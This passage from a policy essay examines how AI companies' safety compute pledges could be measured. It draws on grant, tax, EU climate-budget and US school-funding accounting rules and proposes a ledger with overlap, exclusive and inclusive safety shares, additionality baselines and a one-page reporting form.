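| No separable part; favoured use is 5% of the total | Nothing, unless the software passes a stricter innovation test | 0 units |

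A checker could apply this rule without knowing what a hypothetical safety-only system would have cost. The company would also have a reason to keep its safety components identifiable, since those count in full. But 25 percent is arbitrary. The rule counts 10 units of the monitoring system's cost as safety spending, although safety adds 15, and it would count the same 10 whether safety made up 10 percent of the use or 90. A company that had reached 10 percent could not raise its reported total by using the system more for safety.

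The timing rule is the most useful part for a pledge, because it would stop a company from relabeling an existing monitor as safety spending the month after making the pledge. A company must classify its software based on its intent and the facts when development began. If it later improves the software for another use, it treats the improvement separately. Suppose the company first spent 25 units building a monitor to catch faults for customers, and later spent 15 units extending it to catch sabotage. Only the 15 units, the incremental cost, could count as safety spending.

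Under another part of the same regulation, if at least 80 percent of the research on a product consists of qualifying experiments, the rest can count too, so long as it meets some other conditions. If the product falls short, the company may apply the test to a smaller component. Under a similar rule for safety, a 100-unit project that was 60 percent safety work would fail. But if it contained a 50-unit component of which 45 units were safety work, the component would pass at 90 percent, and all 50 units would count. This rule would be stricter than sorting whole projects by their main purpose, but it would still count the component's other 5 units as safety work.

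### Who can ask for the money back?

Grant rules, contract standards and tax regulations all protect whoever is paying. If a grant recipient charges the government for an unallowable cost, it has to refund the money with interest under section 200.410 of the eCFR. A contractor that changes its accounting practices can face adjustments to its contract prices. Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* notes that the board had to exempt some of the changes caused by its own repeals. A company that claims too large a research credit underpays its tax.

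A voluntary safety pledge usually has no such payer, because the company spends its own money. The five senators who asked OpenAI about its 20 percent pledge, for example, could not demand a refund.

The rules also work largely because there is a separate payer. The terms of a grant define which costs qualify before any money is paid. A recipient that is unsure whether a cost will count can ask the agency for written approval in advance, and if its time records are inadequate, the government can require certified activity reports. The agency also has a reason to resist a split that charges too much to the grant, since it would have to pay more. When a company makes a pledge on its own, it defines what counts, chooses the method and publishes the result, and it benefits from every choice that raises the figure.

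The charity rule is the closest match, because it governs what an organisation reports and doesn't give donors a refund. Auditors must gather evidence about joint costs when the amounts are large enough to matter, and donors can stop giving. Even so, 16 years after the profession adopted the three criteria, *Journal of Accountancy* described recent press reports that questioned how subjective charities' figures were. Safety pledges would start with weaker checks, since no standard requires an auditor to look at them.

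The analogy is stronger when a company's promise is part of a contract with a particular partner. A research programme with a written agreement for a stated number of GPU-hours might be able to insist on receiving them. But most pledges and figures that AI companies have published are addressed to the public. A grant recipient that charges 30 units for a system whose allowable share is 21.8 owes the government 8.2 units plus interest, while an AI company that made the same error in a safety report could correct the number on its website without repaying anyone.

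## What have public budgets shown about earmarks and overlapping targets?

Governments have made promises like OpenAI's for decades, reserving part of a budget for purposes such as the climate or poor children's schooling. Such a promise is an earmark, a rule that reserves money or capacity for a named purpose. An earmark can fail if a government counts the same money towards several purposes, or if it spends the earmarked money as promised but withdraws other money it was already spending on the same purpose. The European Union's climate targets show the first problem in unusual detail because the EU's auditors recalculated them. US school funding has long had rules against the second.

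### Weighting spending at 0, 40 or 100 percent

In 2013, EU leaders agreed that climate action would make up at least 20 percent of EU spending from 2014 to 2020. Much of that spending serves several aims. A new railway, for example, can take lorries off the road but may be built mainly to carry trade between regions.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, calculates climate spending by giving each type of spending a coefficient. It counts 100 percent of the money if it expects a substantial contribution to climate aims, 40 percent for a moderate contribution, and nothing for little or no effect. If a region spends €100 million on wind farms at 100 percent, €200 million on a railway at 40 percent and €300 million on a motorway at zero, its climate spending is €180 million, or 30 percent of the total. Counting the railway in full would give 50 percent, and leaving it out would give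 16.7 percent.

The method takes little work, since an official needs to know only the project's type. But nobody has measured whether 40 percent of a railway serves the climate, and the figure is the same for a line that replaces thousands of car journeys as for one that runs nearly empty.

The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) traces the coefficients to labels called the Rio markers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced these in 1998 to track aid that served the environmental treaties of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. A donor marks a project "principal" if climate is a fundamental reason for it, meaning the donor would not otherwise have funded it or designed it that way. It marks a project "significant" if climate is a stated aim but not the main one.

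The OECD meant the markers to give only a rough indication of climate finance. Each marker applies to a whole project, and a project can have several. A €10 million forestry project marked for both climate and biodiversity appears at full value on both lists, so adding the lists together counts it as €20 million. The Commission avoided some of this double counting by converting the markers into percentages, but the percentages look more exact than the markers they are based on.

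### How 20 percent became 13

In June 2021, the Commission reported that it had met its target, with €216 billion of climate spending, or 20.1 percent of the budget. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's outside auditor, estimated that the true figure was about €144 billion, or 13 percent.

The auditors examined every programme that supplied more than 2 percent of the reported climate total. They compared the Commission's coefficients with scientific studies, the Commission's own evaluations and samples of projects from earlier audits. Then they recalculated the total using coefficients they considered more reasonable, on the same scale of 0, 40 and 100. The seven corrections below account for about €70 billion of the €72 billion difference between the reported and recalculated totals.

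| Type of spending | Reported as climate spending (€ billion) | Likely overstatement (€ billion) | One of the auditors' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm payments outside the "greening" scheme | 17.5 | 17.5 | Weak penalties for breaking environmental rules |
| Payments to farms in difficult areas, such as mountains | 16.1 | 16.1 | They help keep up farming and its emissions |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 11.6 | Few sampled projects had any link to climate |
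| Environmental schemes on farms | 15.7 | 9.4 | Many focus on biodiversity |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 | Lower yields may move production elsewhere |
| Railways under the Connecting Europe Facility | 15.3 | 9.2 | Similar railways counted at 40 percent under other funds |
| Electricity links under the same facility | 2.8 | 1.7 | Much of the electricity came from non-renewable sources |

In the last four rows, the auditors lowered the coefficient from 100 to 40 percent, which removes 60 percent of the amount.

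The largest correction was to the farm payments in the first row. The Commission counted 8 percent of them, which implies a budget of about €219 billion. It reasoned that farmers could lose up to a fifth of their payments for breaking rules on matters such as soil erosion, so it treated a fifth of the money as making a moderate contribution, which counts at 40 percent (20 percent times 40 percent is 8 percent). The auditors found that actual penalties were far smaller and that farmers often got only a warning.

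The Commission had assumed that spending on village services made a moderate contribution to climate action. The auditors sampled 17 of these projects and found that ten were for local roads and only two had a link to climate action. In a sample of 78 local development projects, one had such a link.

Some errors came from counting the same kind of project differently in different funds. Railways counted at 100 percent toward climate spending under the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for transport and energy links, but at 40 percent under the EU's regional funds. Power lines counted at 100 percent under the facility and at zero under the regional funds. The law fixed these percentages, called coefficients, for some funds but not for others, so the Commission could change the rest afterwards. It applied the next budget's coefficients to the facility's old projects, which raised their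 reported climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion.

The Commission also generally counted money it had planned or committed, whether or not anyone spent it. For the European Social Fund it counted actual spending, but it included money from member states' own budgets, which overstated the EU's contribution by €1.5 billion. If a member state also reported its share as national climate spending, both it and the EU would count the same money, just as the giver and the receiver of cloud credits can both count them.

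The method leaves out harm because a coefficient can't be negative, so a harmful project scores zero at worst. Modelling studies cited by the auditors suggest that without direct payments to farmers, emissions from EU farms would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower, though a rise in emissions elsewhere would offset part of this. France scores its national budget on a scale that includes −1 for spending that damages the environment. In its 2020 report, it classed 6.6 percent of the budget as favourable, 1.7 percent as unfavourable and 0.9 percent as mixed. A company that reported safety spending this way would have to say which of its safety projects also made its models more dangerous.

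The auditors' figure is also an estimate, and they call their amounts indicative. Where two funds gave railways different coefficients, the auditors used the lower one, and the Commission could argue for the higher. They also had to use a scale with only three steps. But only very favourable assumptions would restore the €72 billion they removed, because much of it came from projects with little or no connection to the climate.

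### A stricter target for the recovery fund

The regulation for the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, required each member state to reserve at least 37 percent of its allocation for climate action and set a coefficient for each of 181 types of activity. By February 2024, the national plans included €275 billion of climate spending, or 42.5 percent of €648 billion.

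In *Green transition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors judged the legal coefficients for railways, electricity grids and new energy-efficient buildings too generous. It put the likely overstatement at €34.5 billion but gave no corrected total. Subtracting that amount leaves about €241 billion, or 37.1 percent, almost exactly the legal minimum. Because the minimum applies to each country separately, some countries could be below it.

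The auditors' correction for new buildings is debatable. The law counts an efficient new building at 40 percent, but the auditors would count it at zero because it saves no energy. That is true compared with building nothing, but a country that needs a hospital will probably build one anyway, and an efficient hospital uses less energy than an ordinary one. The right coefficient depends on what the country would have built without the fund, which is the same question that makes additionality hard to check.

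The auditors also examined 24 investments in Greece, Croatia, Portugal and Slovakia, and found that the climate coefficient was not fully justified for 19 of the 55 parts that had one. Slovakia had classified plans for "soft tourism" in two national parks as adaptation to climate change, at 100 percent, but the auditors thought they belonged under tourism, at zero. It had also given a climate coefficient to administrative costs, including the salaries of existing staff who managed the fund. Portugal counted money in full as adapting forests to climate change, but used it to design and renovate rural civil protection centres.

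A country could apply a category like this too broadly without lying about what it bought. Slovakia openly described its plans as tourism plans, and the Commission approved the category. A published description of each project therefore helps a checker only if someone compares the description with the category.

Dividing projects into parts should reduce such errors. Croatia separated structural work on buildings from energy-saving work and gave the structural work no climate coefficient, but the other three countries counted similar projects whole. Across the fund, undivided projects accounted for 44 percent of the expected climate contribution.

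Averages can hide differences even within one type of work. A building renovation counts at 40 percent, or at 100 percent if the renovations in its scheme save at least 30 percent of energy on average. If one building saves 10 percent and an identical one saves 50 percent, both count in full. An AI company could similarly get full credit for a weak safety project by grouping it with a strong one.

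Planned amounts were a problem here too. The fund pays countries for reaching targets, not for their costs, and an investment's planned cost still counts towards the climate share even if the country spends less. Portugal, for example, set aside €300 million to renovate private buildings, with a target of 1 million square metres. By the time of the audit, projects worth €123 million covered 10 million square metres. Countries must report their actual climate spending to the Commission, but the Commission doesn't use those figures to check the 37 percent.

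The Commission's public scoreboard for the fund counts some progress twice. Each investment has a primary and a secondary policy area. If both are the green transition, each of its targets that the country meets counts double. The Commission estimates that this affected about 1.8 percent of the parts in the original plans. Giving all of a country's targets the same value probably distorts the scoreboard more. In one Portuguese scheme, renovating 45,000 square metres counts as much as renovating 315,000.

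The auditors found that, despite these faults, the 37 percent target prompted countries to include projects linked to climate. A badly measured target can still change what people propose, although it can't show by how much.

### One euro and several targets

According to the research institute IDDRI, the EU's current budget aims to spend 30 percent on climate and has a biodiversity target that rises from 7.5 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in 2026 and 2027. Restoring a peat bog stores carbon and protects rare plants, so it may count towards both targets. This overlap is a problem only if someone adds the targets together and concludes that 40 percent of the budget goes to climate and nature.

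The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the two targets from 2028 with a single 35 percent target for climate and environment. Each type of activity would have separate coefficients for cutting emissions, adapting to climate change and the environment, but only the highest would count towards the target. A €100 million wetland project with coefficients of 40, 100 and 100 percent would therefore count as €100 million, rather than the €240 million reached by adding its three contributions.

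Using only the highest coefficient stops the EU from counting more than 100 percent of a project towards this target, but it doesn't prevent overlap with other aims. The Commission would also track spending on social policy, and a project to insulate social housing could have a high coefficient for both. A reader would still need to know how much money was counted in both totals.

The proposal's 35 percent target applies to the budget excluding defence and security spending. In a hypothetical budget of €1,000 billion, with €200 billion for defence and security, the target would require €280 billion, or 28 percent of the total. A reader who overlooks the base will overestimate the share, as with Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute.

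The proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process when D'Alfonso, Mileusnic and Peters (2026) summarised it in *Budget expenditure tracking and performance framework*. In *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026), the European Court of Auditors welcomes a single set of categories and coefficients for the whole budget, which would remove some of the old inconsistencies. But it finds that some categories overlap, some coefficients are wrong, and the figures would still be based on estimates instead of actual spending. It warns that the EU could again overstate its contribution.

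The campaign group ClientEarth also fears that the EU will label large sums as green without justification, and wants to raise the target to 50 percent. But a higher target would give officials more reason to choose generous labels, so raising it would be safer once the categories were tighter.

### When earmarked money replaces other money

All of this concerns what money counts towards, but a government can count every euro correctly without increasing funding for the purpose it promised to support.

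Suppose a city spends €10 million a year on parks, and the national government gives it another €2 million that it must spend on parks. The city spends the grant as required, but cuts its own contribution to €8 million and uses the saved €2 million to repair roads. An auditor can trace every euro of the grant to a park, but the parks have no more money than before, so the grant has in effect paid for roads. Economists call money fungible because one euro can take the place of another, and Anthropic uses the same word for its compute.

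The recovery fund shows how hard it is to tell new spending from old. The four countries in the auditors' sample generally chose projects that were ready to start, following the Commission's advice. Some were the kind that other EU programmes typically paid for, and others had been waiting for money. The fund probably added something when it paid for a stalled project, but it may have added little when it paid for one that another programme would have financed. The auditors also found four cases of railway or renewable energy maintenance, which can be part of a government's ordinary running costs.

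The EU's greening scheme paid farmers for practices that help the climate and the environment, but studies found that it changed practices on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland, because its requirements largely matched what farmers already did. The Court of Auditors nevertheless kept the scheme's €28 billion in its corrected climate total of 13 percent, because the spending complied with the Commission's method.

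Two studies of US school funding tried to measure directly how much new money replaced existing spending. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) followed states over time and compared those that earmark lottery profits for schools with those that use them in other ways. Evans and Zhang estimated that an earmarked dollar raised school spending by more than half a dollar but less than a full dollar, so states used part of the money to replace what they would have spent on schools anyway. An earmarked dollar still raised school spending more than a lottery dollar without the earmark.

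A comparison like this is weakened by the fact that states that earmark lottery money for schools may differ from other states in ways that also affect school budgets. A state whose voters care strongly about education might adopt the earmark and also raise school spending for other reasons. Following the same states over time reduces this problem but can't remove it if voters' priorities change.

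Nora Gordon (2004), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, studied Title I, a programme through which the federal government gives school districts money according to how many poor children live there. For years at a time, the formula relied on old census figures. When new figures replaced them, some districts' grants jumped and others' fell, even though the number of poor children had been changing gradually. Local officials did not control these jumps and falls, so Gordon could compare districts whose grants changed by different amounts for reasons unrelated to that year's budget decisions.

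At first, the extra grants raised school spending, with little sign that they replaced local funding. But within three years, local governments had offset a substantial part of the change by adjusting their own contributions. Data from the first year alone would have suggested that the grants worked almost exactly as intended. The delay is plausible because local governments set their taxes and budgets before they know what the grant will be, so they need time to respond.

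### Rules against replacement

US law has two main rules to prevent this in schools. One, called maintenance of effort, requires grant recipients to keep up their own spending. Under the federal schools law, a district can lose part of its grant if state and local spending on its schools falls below 90 percent of the previous year's level.

This rule is easy to check from published accounts, but it lets districts replace a lot of their own spending with grant money. A district that spends $100 million could cut its spending by 10 percent three years in a row, to $72.9 million, and pass each time. The rule also compares a district's spending with what it spent before, not with what it would have spent without the grant. If a district planned to raise spending from $100 million to $108 million but drops the plan when an $8 million grant arrives, its own spending hasn't fallen, so it passes.

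The other rule, "supplement, not supplant", requires districts to use Title I money to add to state and local money, not replace it. This addresses the right question, but an auditor who takes the rule literally has to establish what a district would have bought without the grant.

Auditors used to presume that a district was replacing its own money if it spent the grant on something the law already required, something it had paid for itself the year before, or a service it gave to other pupils at its own expense. A district could rebut the presumption, for example by showing from its budget records that it would otherwise have had to cut a teaching post. The auditor then had to judge whether the district would have cut it.

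The test also affected what schools bought. A separate reading class for a few pupils was easy to defend as an extra, but better teaching for the whole school was harder to distinguish from what the district already owed its pupils. Schools therefore had a reason to choose purchases that were easy to document as extras over those that would help most. Strict counting of safety work could have a similar effect.

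Congress changed the test in 2015. A district must now show that its method for distributing state and local money gives each Title I school everything it would have received if it were not in the programme. The district no longer has to prove that each purchase is an extra. An auditor can check that the method ignores Title I status and compare it with what schools received.

A hypothetical school district gives $5 million of its own money to each of two schools of the same size. One school also gets a $500,000 Title I grant. The table shows two ways the district could use the grant to save itself money.

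| | District money, Title I school | District money, other school | Title I grant | Total | Result under the 2015 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | $5 million | $5 million | None | $10 million | Not applicable |
| District adds the grant to its own money | $5 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $10.5 million | Pass |
| District cuts only the Title I school | $4.5 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $10 million | Fail |
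| District cuts both schools equally | $4.75 million | $4.75 million | $500,000 | $10 million | Pass |

In the last row, the district treats both schools alike and has cut its own spending by only 5 percent, so it passes both the 2015 test and the maintenance-of-effort rule. Yet total spending is the same as before the grant, and the Title I school is $250,000 better off at the expense of the other school. The 2015 test is therefore good at detecting whether a district takes money away from the schools it was supposed to help, but not whether the grant increased school spending overall.

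### Applying this to compute

An AI company could use similar coefficients, perhaps counting research on aligning future models at 100 percent, preference training at 40 percent and ordinary product testing at zero. That would be quicker than estimating the cost of systems nobody built, and less extreme than counting all dual-purpose work or none of it. But the company would benefit from setting the coefficients too high, so it would need to publish them before using the compute and apply them to all similar projects. If it changed them later, it would have to recalculate earlier years and show both sets of figures, so that readers could separate a change in spending from a change in method.

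The same resource can count towards several pledges if the company states how much the pledges overlap. For a single safety total, the EU's proposed rule of using only the highest coefficient would work well. A test that serves both a biosecurity pledge and a cybersecurity pledge would enter the total once, at its full cost or less, depending on the coefficient.

Replacement is the harder problem, and Gordon's results suggest that a check in the first year would come too early. A company might give its safety team new chips in the month of the announcement, then give it none each time it expanded its data centres. A maintenance-of-effort rule would not catch this if it only required the company to use as many GPU-hours for safety as the year before. Because compute at AI companies is growing so fast, the required minimum would have to rise with the company's total compute.

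The 2015 school test might transfer better. A company could show that it uses the same method to allocate ordinary research compute to every team, and that the safety team receives its normal allocation before the company adds the pledged amount. A checker could test this without judging the purpose of each experiment. But the method couldn't be based on a team's commercial value, because the safety team's normal allocation might then be close to nothing.

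The EU's auditors could recalculate the climate share because the Commission had published the amounts by programme, its coefficients were known, and the auditors had a legal mandate to examine the records. Outsiders checking OpenAI's pledge have none of these. Title I districts can lose federal money if they break the rules, a risk that companies with voluntary pledges don't face.

Legal powers did not make the public figures correct from the start, either. The auditors published their correction of the climate total in 2022, after the seven-year budget had ended. In 2016 they had warned that the EU was at serious risk of missing its target and recommended a system to monitor what climate spending delivered. The Commission declined, saying it would create more administrative work for the member states.

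## How can the overlap be put into numbers?

An AI company could make its safety total as open to correction as the EU's climate total by publishing a ledger of its compute. The hypothetical company below used 1,000 units of compute in a year, and each unit appears in only one row.

| Activity | Units | In the safety total? | In the commercial total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 450 | No | Yes |
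| Capability research | 400 | No | Yes |
| Post-training that also teaches refusals | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-release safety tests | 20 | Yes | No |
| Alignment and interpretability research | 30 | Yes | No |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 950 |

### The overlap formula

Let S be everything the company claims as safety and C everything it claims as commercial. Here S is 150 and C is 950, which add up to 1,100 units, although the company used only 1,000. Let U be the union of the two claims, meaning every unit that the company claims for at least one purpose, counted once. Then:

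Overlap = S + C − U = 150 + 950 − 1,000 = 100

The overlap is two thirds of the safety claim. Anyone with the ledger can find it faster by adding the two rows marked "yes" twice. The formula is for outsiders who have only the totals, and it works only if both totals use the same unit and cover the same period.

Outsiders usually won't know U either. Some chips are idle or do other work, such as payroll, so U can be smaller than the company's total compute. Using total compute in place of U gives the smallest possible overlap, which is 100 units here. The largest is 150, if every safety unit is also counted as commercial and 50 units served neither purpose. So an outsider who knows S, C and total compute can conclude that between zero and 50 units went to safety alone. If the company publishes only its safety total, the overlap could be from zero to 150.

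### Three shares from one ledger

The inclusive safety share is the share of resources that serves safety, including dual-purpose work. In the ledger it is 150 out of 1,000, or 15 percent. The exclusive safety share is the share that serves safety and no commercial purpose, which is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. A company could also count dual-purpose work at half its value. The share would then be 50 plus half of 100, which is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 percent.

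All three come from one expression, in which E is the exclusive amount, D the dual-purpose amount, T the total and w the weight that dual-purpose work receives:

Safety share = (E + w × D) / T

Setting w at 0 gives the exclusive share and setting it at 1 gives the inclusive share. The EU's weight of 40 percent for a moderate contribution would give a share of 9 percent. A company that has estimated how much safety adds to the cost of each dual-purpose activity could use a different weight for each row.

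Companies that report the same half-weighted 10 percent can differ in ways a reader would care about. Each of the three companies below used 1,000 units and could report 10 percent.

| Company | Safety only | Dual-purpose | Exclusive share | Half-weighted share | Inclusive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company in the ledger | 50 | 100 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| A company with a separate safety laboratory | 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
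| A company that counts only product safety | 0 | 200 | 0% | 10% | 20% |

Someone who thinks product safety would happen anyway should prefer the second company, while someone who wants as much protection as possible in the products people use might prefer the third. Given the exclusive and inclusive shares, either reader can apply their own weight.

Both ends of a range from 5 to 15 percent are exact counts under different definitions, though the range may look evasive or like a margin of error. Readers can easily lose the definitions when they repeat the numbers. When Altman promised "at least 20%" of OpenAI's computing resources in August 2024, Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that the company would allocate "up to 20%", a promise a company could keep by using nothing. It would therefore be safer to publish a sentence such as "5 percent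 served safety alone, and another 10 percent served both safety and products" than "5 to 15 percent".

A dispute over safety staff shows the problem with not publishing both ends of the range. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources for people who work on safety. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The 373 were a little over 3 percent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

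Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams, but it declined to give its own number. Glass.ai had searched broadly, including temporary fellows and people who report software bugs for rewards, so its count doesn't cleanly isolate people who work only on safety. Glass.ai and Anthropic could both be roughly right if many engineers do some safety work and far fewer do only safety work. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a count of each group. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that HR departments already record staff by role, and that reporting headcount takes little extra infrastructure.

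Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute probably lies between its exclusive and inclusive shares. The rule for ties that The Indian Express reported leaves out some dual-purpose work, but mixed projects mainly about safety may count in full. Without knowing the size of the overlap, outsiders can't tell how far the exclusive share is below 6 percent.

### What happens when one row moves?

Pre-release tests are the most debatable row in the ledger, because any software company tests its products before selling them. The next table shows the shares if the company keeps its 20 units of tests classified as safety work, counts them under both headings, or treats them as an ordinary cost of releasing a product.

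| Tests count as | S | C | Overlap | Exclusive share | Half-weighted share | Inclusive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 150 | 950 | 100 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Both | 150 | 970 | 120 | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| Commercial only | 130 | 970 | 100 | 3% | 8% | 13% |

The tests use 2 percent of the company's compute, but moving them out of the safety-only category cuts the exclusive share by two fifths. The inclusive share falls by about an eighth at most. The exclusive share is harder to inflate with product work, but it is the most sensitive to a disagreement over one small item. Splitting the row by purpose helps. If 12 of the 20 units were used to test for dangerous abilities and 8 to test whether the product worked well, the exclusive share would be 4.2 percent.

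The overlap is 100 units in both the first and last rows of the table, but its share of the safety claim rises from two thirds to more than three quarters. A company should therefore report the overlap both in units and as a proportion of its claim.

Changing the base can affect the reported share more than changing a row. If the company leaves out customer inference, as Anthropic did, its base falls from 1,000 units to 550. Its exclusive share becomes 9.1 percent and its inclusive share 27.3 percent, assuming that all of its monitoring counts as research. The company can therefore truthfully report anything from 5 to 27 percent from the same ledger.

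Journalists easily lose track of what a percentage is a share of. Mint and Business Today reported Anthropic's 12 percent as safety's share of the research that AI carries out, while EconoTimes reported it as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used. If EconoTimes's version applied to the invented company, AI-driven work would have used 66 of its 550 research units, but the figure wouldn't show how many of those 66 went to safety. In the Mint and Business Today version, the figure gives safety's share of the AI-driven work but doesn't show how much compute that work used.

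A company may also want to classify a row differently for a regulator. Some AI rules apply only above a certain development cost or amount of compute, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes ways to count these that limit gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks. Suppose a rule applied to companies that use more than 450 units for development and exempted safety work. The invented company uses 400 units for capability research and 60 for post-training, so it would be over the limit unless it called the post-training safety work. The rule would give it a second reason to do so, in addition to its pledge. Counting the post-training in full as development would remove that second reason, but it could also make a company near the limit reluctant to train its model to refuse more requests. If the company used one ledger for both the pledge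 and the regulator, readers could at least see when it had claimed the same 60 units as safety in one report and as development in another.

### Did the pledge add anything?

Suppose the company made its pledge at the end of last year. Last year it used the same 1,000 units for the same six activities, but it booked monitoring only as a product cost, so it claimed 110 units for safety. This year it counts monitoring as safety too, so it claims 150. It can announce that safety compute rose by 36 percent, or from 11 to 15 percent of the total, although it gave safety no additional compute.

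To find the real change, the company has to restate last year's claim using this year's definitions. The restated claim is 150, so the reported rise of 40 units comes entirely from relabelling existing resources.

One sign of this is that the overlap rose from 60 units to 100 while the exclusive share stayed at 5 percent. But the company could hide that sign by also taking monitoring out of its commercial total. C would fall to 910, the overlap would stay at 60, and S minus the overlap would rise from 50 to 90, which looks like an exclusive share of 9 percent. The monitoring would still serve customers as before, so a checker should work out the exclusive share from what each activity does, regardless of which account the company puts it in.

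Additionality is the difference between what the company spent and what it would have spent without the pledge:

Additionality = actual spending − counterfactual spending

The company was already running the monitoring system, so it would presumably have used 150 units with or without the pledge, which makes additionality zero.

A transfer of staff can be better evidence of a real change than a renamed team, because the people who move should be doing different work and a checker could look for the matching drop in the teams they left. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Everyone who moved adds to an inclusive count of safety staff, but the exclusive count may have risen much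 less because security and monitoring also protect the business.

The apparent size of the transfer depends on the baseline and the period. Adding 100 people would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff by Glass.ai's count of 119, but it would be a smaller proportional increase on the larger number that Anthropic implies. Those 100 people would contribute about 11.5 person-years if they moved only for the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next model, compared with 100 if they stayed for a full year.

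### Choosing a baseline

When the counterfactual is harder to guess, a checker needs a baseline to stand in for it. The choice of baseline matters most when the company is growing. Suppose that a year later the invented company's compute has doubled to 2,000 units and its safety claim, under the same definitions, has risen from 150 units to 240. Over the same year, a rival's safety share has fallen from 14 percent to 10 percent.

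| Baseline | Assumed safety compute without the pledge | Additionality |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's amount | 150 | +90 |
| Last year's share (15%) | 300 | −60 |
| The rival's current share (10%) | 200 | +40 |
| Last year's share, less the rival's fall of 4 points (11%) | 220 | +20 |

Last year's amount is the easiest baseline to check and, for a growing company, the easiest to exceed. A company that used this baseline and did not restate its claim from before the pledge would report an even larger rise, of 130 units from the old figure of 110.

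Using last year's share as the baseline allows for growth, but it is only appropriate if safety work should grow as fast as everything else. That may be wrong for research that depends more on people than on chips, or in a year when one large training run greatly increases the total. The −60 in the table means that the company gave safety a smaller part of its growth than it would have at the old share, not that the pledge reduced safety work.

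A rival's share helps account for changes that affect the whole industry, such as a new law or cheaper monitoring. But if the rival has made its own pledge, its share includes the effect the checker is trying to remove. The rival may also sell more to customers and do less research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that companies' different ways of working can make their compute categories hard to compare, and a rival doesn't have to adopt anyone else's definitions.

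The last row of the table partly corrects for this by comparing changes instead of levels, which economists call difference-in-differences. If the rival counted its tests more generously in both years, the effect mostly cancels out. The method still assumes that the two companies' shares would have moved together without the pledge, and one rival is weak evidence for that.

An honest budget from before the pledge would be better evidence than any of these baselines. If that budget had set aside 230 units for safety, the pledge would have added about 10. Without such a budget, last year's share is the stricter of the two baselines that need only the company's own records. A company that reports both shows how much of its increase came from growth.

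The total also doesn't show which kinds of safety spending grew. Suppose all 90 extra units went to monitoring, because the company now runs more agents, and the other safety rows stayed the same. The inclusive share would fall from 15 percent to 12, but the exclusive share would halve, from 5 percent to 2.5. The company would probably have bought most of that monitoring for its own protection, so even the 90-unit increase would be weak evidence that the pledge had worked.

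### Two pledges and one programme

The overlap formula works for promises as well as purposes. Suppose that in the ledger's year the company promised a government 50 units of safety work with no product use, and promised a research charity 20 units of pre-release tests. If the company counts the same 20 units of tests towards both promises, its two reports add up to 70 units, but it used only 50 + 20 − 20 = 50.

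Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* lists a case of this kind, though without amounts. It matches the company's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, to four sets of commitments, including the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers and the safety commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. This is fine because one certificate can satisfy any number of promises to have good management, but it would be a problem if the promises were for amounts. If the certification had taken 5 units of resources and each of four reports claimed all 5, a reader who added them would get 20.

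With more than two pledges, the formula becomes awkward. For three, a checker adds the three claims, subtracts what each pair shares, and adds back what all three share. If all three claims consist of the same 20 units of tests, the total is 60 − 60 + 20 = 20. A simpler method is to add a column to the ledger for each pledge and count each row once if it serves at least one pledge.

Shared programmes also complicate additionality. Suppose the company would have run no tests without a pledge, but either its pledge to the charity or its pledge to the government would have been enough to make it run all 20 units. The two pledges together added 20 units, but each judged separately added nothing, because the company would have run the same tests for the other partner. A checker should therefore calculate the additionality of overlapping pledges as a group. If each partner wants its own figure,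 the checker could credit the older pledge with the tests and ask what the newer one added.

### A one-page form

A company could report all of this on one page. Here is the form for the invented company in the year of its pledge.

| Line | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Base | All compute used, including customer inference: 1,000 units |
| Period | The full year, with the previous year for comparison |
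| Unit | GPU-hours used, with each type of chip weighted by its speed |
| Categories | Customer inference 450; capability research 400; post-training that also teaches refusals 60; monitoring 40; pre-release safety tests 20; alignment and interpretability research 30. A definition of each, and any change since last year |
| Overlap | 100 units, from post-training and monitoring. Exclusive safety share 5%; inclusive safety share 15% |
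| Change from baseline | None against last year's amount or share. The rise in the safety claim from 110 to 150 comes from reclassifying monitoring |
| Other pledges served | The tests count towards promises to a government and a charity, and the alignment and interpretability research towards the promise to the government |

Companies may object that the form reveals too much to rivals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates data on compute use as highly sensitive, because they show a company's resources and how productively it uses them, and notes that many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. But most of the form works just as well in percentages. A company could set its first year's total at 100 and give the actual GPU-hours only to a checker. Rivals would still learn how fast its compute was growing and how much went to research, so some companies might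 publish only the safety rows and combine the rest.

Press reports of Anthropic's September figures give the base, the period and part of the categories. None gives an overlap, a comparison with an earlier period or a list of other pledges that the same work served. If Anthropic keeps its definitions the same, its July week could become the baseline for later measurements.

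## What can compute records and an audit establish?

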